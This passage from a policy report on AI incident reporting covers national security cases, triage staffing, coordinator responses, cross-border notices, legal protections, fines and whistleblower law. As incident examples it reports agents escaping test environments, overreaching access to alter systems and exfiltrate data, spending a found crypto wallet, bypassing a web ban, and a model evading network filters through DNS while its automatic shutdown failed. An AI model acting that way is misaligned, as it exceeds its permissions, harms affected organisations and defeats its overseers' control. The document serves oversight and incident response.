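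1. **Preparation:** before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident.
2. **Rapid response:** the developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency coordinates containment if necessary.
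3. **Hardening defences:** the agency can investigate the cause, with access to the model and its records. It can then order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

In Ortega's example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that nobody could get round the model's safeguards, so the discovery clearly counts as an incident. The developer phones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid's operators and tells the police what it knows about the attacker. After 20 days, when the danger is over, investigators study the attacker's exchanges with the model and find the trick that defeated its safeguards. The agency then makes all developers test their models against similar tricks.

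Tying reports to a company's own claims means staff don't have to guess whether an event "could plausibly" lead to disaster, but it also gives companies an incentive to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The regime covers only released models, though he notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too.

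Little of this existed in the United States by late 2026. Anthropic's Risk Reports somewhat resemble a national security case, but the company writes them under its own policy. California's 24-hour deadline covers only emergencies. No federal agency had the power to investigate an AI incident and then order safety changes across the industry. The European Commission's powers come closer, but only for models on the EU market. Ortega does not name the agency that would run his regime, so that choice would still be open.

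### How many people triage would need

Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. In one set of tests, for example, the testers had made escaping the closed environment the only way to solve the task, and Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts, which a developer could describe in one summary.

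Counts of more serious events are far smaller. OpenAI published its first six reports under its new disclosure framework in mid-September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later its page listed 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). Parnes estimates more than 80 for four companies, still a tiny fraction of Axios's total.

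The estimate below uses the severity scale from the previous section and rests on these assumptions:

- **All events:** developers flag 30,000 a year, a low reading of "tens of thousands".
- **Serious events:** 100 a year reach level 3 or above, slightly more than Parnes's figure. This includes thefts of model weights and dangerous-capability findings.
- **Limited events:** 3% of the total, or 900, reach level 2. There is little evidence for this share.
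- **Contained events:** eight developers cover the rest in quarterly summaries.
- **Working time:** each employee has 1,600 working hours a year, and one person is on duty at all times.

| Work | Number a year | Assumed hours each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports at levels 3 to 5 | 100 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Reports at level 2 | 900 | 6 | 5,400 |
| Quarterly summaries | 32 | 40 | 1,280 |
| Duty desk, day and night | – | – | 8,736 |
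| **Total** | | | **23,416** |

Dividing the total by 1,600 gives about 15 people. The coordinated-disclosure proposal also budgeted for 15 people to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, at a cost of $8 million, including $6 million for staff. CAISSI would have to give up most of its testing to cover that from its $10 million budget.

The number of staff needed depends heavily on the number of serious reports. With 300 instead of 100, the office would need about 25 people. If developers had to file all 30,000 events separately and each report took six hours to read, the office would need about 113 people for reading alone, plus staff for the duty desk. These figures exclude the time needed to repeat a developer's tests, which could take specialists weeks.

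For each report, the coordinator's first decision is whether someone outside the developer needs to act. The proposal suggests adapting a CISA method for software flaws, whose categories include "Track", "Attend" and "Act". Three of OpenAI's disclosed cases from June 2026, which Financiarul describes, show how this might work:

| Event | Possible decision |
|---|---|
| An agent looking for public information changed an organisation's internal system, kept its access after the changes were undone and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data | **Act:** phone the organisation that day, because the way in may still be open |
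| An agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a task | **Attend:** help find the owner and check whether other agents have used the wallet |
| An agent that was barred from the web used outside services to get round the block | **Track:** compare it with other companies' reports, and move it up if the same route appears again |

### What the coordinator sends back

Developers have little reason to write careful reports if they never hear what happened to the reports. The following would be a workable minimum, and a regulator could adjust the deadlines after a trial.

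| Response | Recipient | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The developer | Same day | A reference number, a named contact and any urgent request |
| Warning | Possible targets | Within hours if the danger continues | Signs to look for, passwords to change and logs to save |
| Lesson | Other developers | Two weeks | The fault and a way to check for it, without the reporting company's name |
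| Outcome | The developer | 30 days | What the coordinator did, or why it did nothing |
| Summary | The public | Every three months | Numbers by kind and severity, typical delays and common causes |

A developer will often have warned the target already. The coordinator should then confirm that the warning reached someone who could act on it. This check might have saved a day when OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public inbox.

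A report can help other developers even when it reaches officials too late to help with the original event. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past network filters by sending its queries through the system that looks up internet addresses. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. A notice within 24 hours could have prompted other companies to close the same route and test their own shutdown switches, even though it could not have stopped that run.

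Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for being the first to find a problem. Because there are so few frontier developers, combining cases from several companies would hide the source better than removing the name from a single report. But if the fault is dangerous, the coordinator shouldn't wait for a second case before sharing the lesson.

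Some information has to stay secret. Officials should classify intelligence about foreign attackers and working instructions for serious attacks. Trade secrets need confidentiality, but this is separate from classification and doesn't require every reader to have a security clearance. Software flaws should stay secret until they are fixed, and can then become public. Intelligence agencies often write a less sensitive version of a report for wider distribution, and the coordinator could do the same for developers and operators without cleared staff.

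Whether to name the victim is a harder question. OpenAI gives each affected organisation the facts and lets it decide whether and when to publish them, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*. Several have asked for confidentiality, which is reasonable for a small organisation with a weakness to fix, but the event should still count in the public totals. Regular publication would also make political interference easier to notice. Congress began asking about CAISSI's missing reports in August, about two months after the White House told CAISSI to stop publishing.

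### When an agent crosses a border

OpenAI has contacted affected organisations in several countries directly, but their governments may still not be told, especially if the organisation is a university or a private company. Governments can also be unaware of related incidents in other countries. Prime Minister Albanese said Australia had not been told that OpenAI's agents had also accessed US government websites, according to Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*.

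Suppose a US developer finds that its agent entered a Dutch hospital's network through a rented server in Singapore. It should tell four parties at the same time:

- the hospital, which needs to secure its systems and may have 24 hours to send its own early warning under the EU's NIS2 rules
- the Dutch government's contact point, which can help the hospital and look for other victims
- the server's owner in Singapore, whose equipment the agent also misused
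- the US coordinator, which can compare the case with others and warn developers

If the model is on the EU market, the developer may also owe the AI Office a report. The US coordinator should check that the Dutch government has received its notice. But the developer should not need American permission to send it, because a diplomatic dispute or a secret investigation in Washington could then leave a hospital exposed.

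Governments then need a way to exchange the fuller reports. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this route because the AI Office will receive reports that could help American officials protect the public. For example, OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but it is unknown whether the company told any US agency.

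An agreement would have to settle who in Washington could read the reports and whether the government could use them against a company. European officials may want firm answers on both points if CAISSI's staff report informally to the White House. Countries could begin by exchanging warnings and anonymised lessons, which are less sensitive than full reports, and add investigation files once they trust each other to handle them properly.

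On 25 September 2026 the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Its most valuable use might be preventing misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials could mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. US officials could use the channel to explain promptly that the agent had acted without instructions, but only if the developer had already told them about the incident. Chinese officials would need some evidence, such as the agent's logs, to believe the explanation.

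## Protecting those who report and penalising those who do not

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, and the developer writes in its report: "We saw agents leave the test network twice last month and kept the tests running." Other developers would know to check for the same fault. But the hospital's lawyers could use the sentence to argue that the company was careless, and a prosecutor could use it to show what managers knew. Rivals and attackers could exploit any technical details. A company that expects this may write only "we observed anomalous behaviour", which doesn't tell other developers what to check for.

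A government can encourage companies to report safety concerns by protecting their reports and punishing them if they stay silent. It can also protect employees who speak up, so that it doesn't depend entirely on what companies tell it.

### What each protection covers

| Protection | What it does | What it costs the public | How to limit the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | Stops journalists, rivals and lawyers from getting the report from the government | Outsiders cannot check the company's account or the agency's response | Publish dates, severity and outcome, and end the exemption after a fixed period |
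| Limit on use in enforcement | Stops officials from using the report as evidence for a fine | An agency may know about carelessness and be unable to punish it | Allow separate investigations, and exclude false reports |
| Limit on use in civil suits | Keeps the report and its drafts out of court | Victims may struggle to prove their case | Leave logs and emails available to the court |
| Secure handling | Restricts trade secrets and attack methods to named officials | Fewer experts can examine the problem | Admit trusted outside reviewers, and lift secrecy once a flaw is fixed |
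| Anonymised pooling | Combines cases so that readers cannot identify the company | Customers cannot tell which company keeps failing | Have the coordinator keep the names and look for repeat cases |

US freedom-of-information law exempts confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that information qualifies if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A requester can still sue for it, so a company cannot be certain it will stay private. A specific exemption in the reporting law would remove most of the doubt. One strict example, a draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee, would make officials withhold certain company submissions "without discretion", even if releasing one would plainly help the public.

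CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyber incidents, is a fuller model for protecting companies that report. Governments generally cannot use information they obtained solely through a company's report to penalise that company. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, and courts cannot admit as evidence the report or documents created solely to prepare it. Courts can still use the company's ordinary logs and emails, so it cannot hide them by attaching copies to its report.

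An AI law would also have to specify whether officials can use evidence that a report leads them to. If they cannot, a company could shield its most damaging email by reporting it first. A better rule would protect the text of the report and let investigators demand the underlying records separately.

Victims also need help, because the developer often holds most of the evidence. The law could leave the developer's notice to an injured party unprotected and require the notice to give the dates, the systems the agent reached and what it did there. The victim would then have basic facts to use in court, and the developer could still discuss causes frankly with the coordinator.

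Some critics object to giving the government technical details at all. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending cyberspace* (2026) argues that a state-run clearinghouse for software flaws "expands state visibility into proprietary algorithms and weights". It argues for decentralised disclosure instead, citing Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave outside organisations direct access to advanced models. The objection is weaker for incident reports, which do not need to include weights or algorithms.

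A government could also fail to keep the information secure. In January 2024, intruders entered a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence of data theft but warned the plants that it was possible. A coordinator for AI reports should therefore collect no more hazardous detail than it needs and leave the rest with the developer until an official has a reason to see it.

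### Protecting the report without excusing the harm

To encourage candour, the law needs to protect the report, but it does not need to give the developer immunity for the harm. Suppose the break-in costs the hospital $30 million. If the law protects only the report, the hospital can sue using its own records and the developer's logs. If the developer has immunity for the harm, the hospital bears the loss, and the developer has less reason to prevent the next break-in.

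A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, offers the second kind. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, it would shield developers from lawsuits over their software's mistakes if they publish how their systems work. Professionals such as doctors and engineers would remain liable for errors in work they did with AI, and the shield would not cover recklessness or misconduct. But the required disclosure covers a model's specifications, so on this account a developer could gain immunity without ever reporting an incident.

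A middle course is to reduce the penalty for a company that reports promptly but still require it to compensate its victims in full. The Justice Department does something similar for corporate crime. Unless there are aggravating circumstances, it generally declines to prosecute a company that comes forward voluntarily, cooperates and fixes the problem, but the company must still give up its illegal profits and compensate victims.

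### The liability advice of November 2026

The Super Intelligence Force discussed legal protection at its meeting on 12 November 2026. News accounts agree that it wanted to reduce companies' fear of legal consequences, but differ on which companies it meant.

| Account | Who would benefit | What officials discussed or advised |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, carried by CNA | Operators of critical infrastructure | Options for disclosing flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences |
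| Bloomberg, relayed by Shorouk News | AI companies | Limits on liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer |
| Geller | Companies that suffer attacks when AI overwhelms their defences | No enforcement action by regulators |

CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* relies on a statement from an administration spokesperson. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* cites an official who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg because the meeting was closed. The official said that agencies' standards for punishing companies might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

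The most direct evidence favours the third version. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller quotes the task force on "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That description fits a bank or hospital whose defences AI has made obsolete, but not a developer whose agent attacked somebody else. An AI company could still benefit as a victim, for example if an intruder used AI to steal its model weights.

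Relief for victims would make it easier for the hospital to report the break-in, but the developer would gain nothing. Relief for developers would encourage them to explain what their agents did. Unless that relief depended on reporting, however, it would excuse the harm and the government might learn nothing.

The advice also has limited legal force. Federal agencies can choose not to bring cases, but that does not stop victims, state attorneys general or the European Commission from acting. A 12-month limit creates another problem, because a company that reports in the eleventh month needs to know whether an agency can use the report against it in the thirteenth. Permanent protection for each report would be more useful than a temporary pause in enforcement.

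Bloomberg, as relayed by Shorouk News, presents the advice as a shift from threats to incentives. In October the task force had warned that late reports and inadequate repairs would "not be tolerated", according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. In an interview described in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Jay Clayton warned developers whose products hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." The Federal Trade Commission had been preparing possible legal action over AI product safety, and its chairman attended the November meeting.

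Press reaction was sceptical. Marchive's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) ("the United States wants to let the models play in peace") interprets the advice as leniency towards AI companies whose models carry out attacks, though the quoted statement does not clearly support this. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) repeats The Next Web's doubt that the industry will report bad news voluntarily. It also notes that the government's statement left open whether reporting would be voluntary and whether the new protection would replace or extend the 2015 information-sharing law.

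### Fines and the size of the company

The table compares maximum fines with the annual revenue of two invented developers. The figures for the two federal bills are based on a report that is 30 days late.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of $5 billion revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| New York: RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.06% | 0.006% |
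| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $30 million | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Moran's bill | $60 million | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | 3% | 3% |

The larger developer earns $1 million in under 11 minutes, so the amount of California's fine would not matter. The fine could still matter as a public finding that the company broke the law.

The federal government has also cast doubt on state penalties. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that may force developers to report information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but a company might choose not to report in the hope that a court will strike down California's reporting duty.

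Even the EU's maximum fine may be too small when a report threatens a major product. Suppose the larger developer expects a report to delay a model and cost it $500 million, and sees a 10% chance of being caught if it doesn't report. Leaving aside lawsuits and lost trust, only a fine above $5 billion would make reporting cheaper. The EU maximum for this developer, $1.5 billion, would be enough only if the chance of being caught were above one in three.

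Better detection can therefore do more than a larger fine. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said officials were not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to check compliance.

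### Contracts, export controls and personal liability

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 threatens AI companies with the loss of national security contracts for limiting how the government uses their technology, rather than for failing to report safety concerns. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a requirement to end contracts with companies that do this repeatedly, while FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* describes this as something agencies "may" do. FEDagent also reports that the White House ordered agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, which had resisted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued.

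The US government has shown it will end contracts, though not over a failure to report. It could write a reporting duty into its contracts with AI developers, as the Pentagon already does for cyber incidents. A contractor that knowingly concealed a serious breach of such a duty while claiming payment could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The duty would affect only companies that sell to the government, and would matter most to those that sell it a lot.

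Export controls can hurt a developer much faster. Emil Michael claimed that the government imposed them on Anthropic within two hours, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has given this account some support. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), Lieu said the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models temporarily. But Lieu said the reason was the models' hacking abilities, and Michael said it was the company's refusal to withdraw a compromised model.

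This sanction is large enough to change a company's decision, but it could discourage reporting, because a company may prefer to say nothing if disclosing a dangerous capability can lead to export controls within hours. A bill introduced by Lieu would require companies to report incidents and would set up a formal procedure for responding, with responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. With published steps, a company would have a better idea of what its report might lead to.

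Personal liability falls on the people who decide whether to report. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. His sentence was three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

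The obstruction charge depended on the existing investigation. An AI executive who keeps quiet about an agent's escape has probably not committed the same offence if no investigation is under way and there is no duty to report. A reporting law could require a named executive to sign each report and a quarterly statement that the company has reported everything it had to. The law could also make it a crime to lie in either.

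The threat of prison for executives would probably deter concealment better than a state fine, because a large company can easily pay $1 million but cannot serve an executive's sentence. Prosecution should be limited to people who knowingly hide or falsify a finding. If honest mistakes could also lead to charges, managers would have a reason not to ask what their agents were doing.

### When employees know first

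OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and July 2026, before the company connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who believes managers are ignoring such signs can give the government a second source of information. Existing laws protect some of these employees.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues |
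| New York: general labour law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body; usually the employer first |
| EU: whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel or an authority |
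| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, security weak enough to allow theft of AI technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |

California also requires large frontier developers to give employees an internal channel for anonymous reports, and to update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation. But the Act's protections cover only employees whose job involves these risks. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices someone copying model weights may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law but not every danger.

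The Medicare case shows another gap. SB 53 would probably not have protected an OpenAI safety employee who told Services Australia about the breach in August 2026. The breach posed no catastrophic risk and did not clearly violate the Act, and the Act does not list foreign agencies as recipients. The simplest remedy is to protect anyone who reports, in good faith, an event that the company must report or could report voluntarily, and to add the affected party to the permitted recipients.

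Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would let employees who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide within 180 days, go to federal court. They could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay.

If only 40 employees can use an unreleased model, a detailed anonymous tip may still reveal who sent it. The coordinator should agree with the employee on what to tell the company and, where possible, word requests for records so that they could pass as part of a routine check.

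### When a contract forbids disclosure

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the terms. That July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether the company's agreements had also discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

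Several US laws override such contracts in part. SB 53 bars developers from using a contract to prevent the employees it covers from making protected reports. An SEC rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

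Each of these laws has conditions that a dangerous-capability finding may not meet. If a test shows that a model can now help someone make a biological weapon, its developer may not have broken any law or misled any investor. An employee outside the safety team who reported the result could be sued for breach of contract. The employee might eventually win by arguing that the contract is against public policy, but few people would risk their savings on that argument.

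Grassley's bill would prevent employers from using contracts to waive its protections, including contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. Any reporting law could add a clause saying that no contract can stop a person from telling the coordinator about a reportable finding. The clause should also cover outside testing firms, because a company like Irregular may see an incident before the developer does and may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

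### Selling shares

A developer preparing to sell shares to the public must describe its material risks in a registration statement. If that document misstates or omits a material fact, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care.

A confidential report to the government does not remove this duty. Suppose a developer tells the coordinator that an intruder has stolen a model's weights, then warns investors only that such a theft "could" happen. A court might find the warning misleading because the theft had already happened. Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced a similar claim after it kept quiet in 2018 about a flaw that had exposed data from its Google+ social network. An appeals court let the investors' case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later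 agreed to pay $350 million to settle it.

Plans to sell shares can also discourage publicity, because US law restricts promotion before a company files its registration statement and lawyers often advise executives to say as little as possible in public. This restriction is not a good reason to delay a confidential report to a safety agency, because reporting an incident is not an offer to sell shares. Officials who read such reports must not trade on them.

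The SEC's four-day rule requires listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents. A company can delay disclosure if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The coordinator may therefore need a quick way to reach the Justice Department when an announcement would expose an unfixed flaw.

Employees of listed companies also have more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, bars listed companies from punishing staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders. People whose tips lead to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. An employee who knows that a company has hidden a serious AI incident from investors may have stronger protection and a larger reward for reporting the deception to the SEC than for reporting the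 danger to an AI agency.
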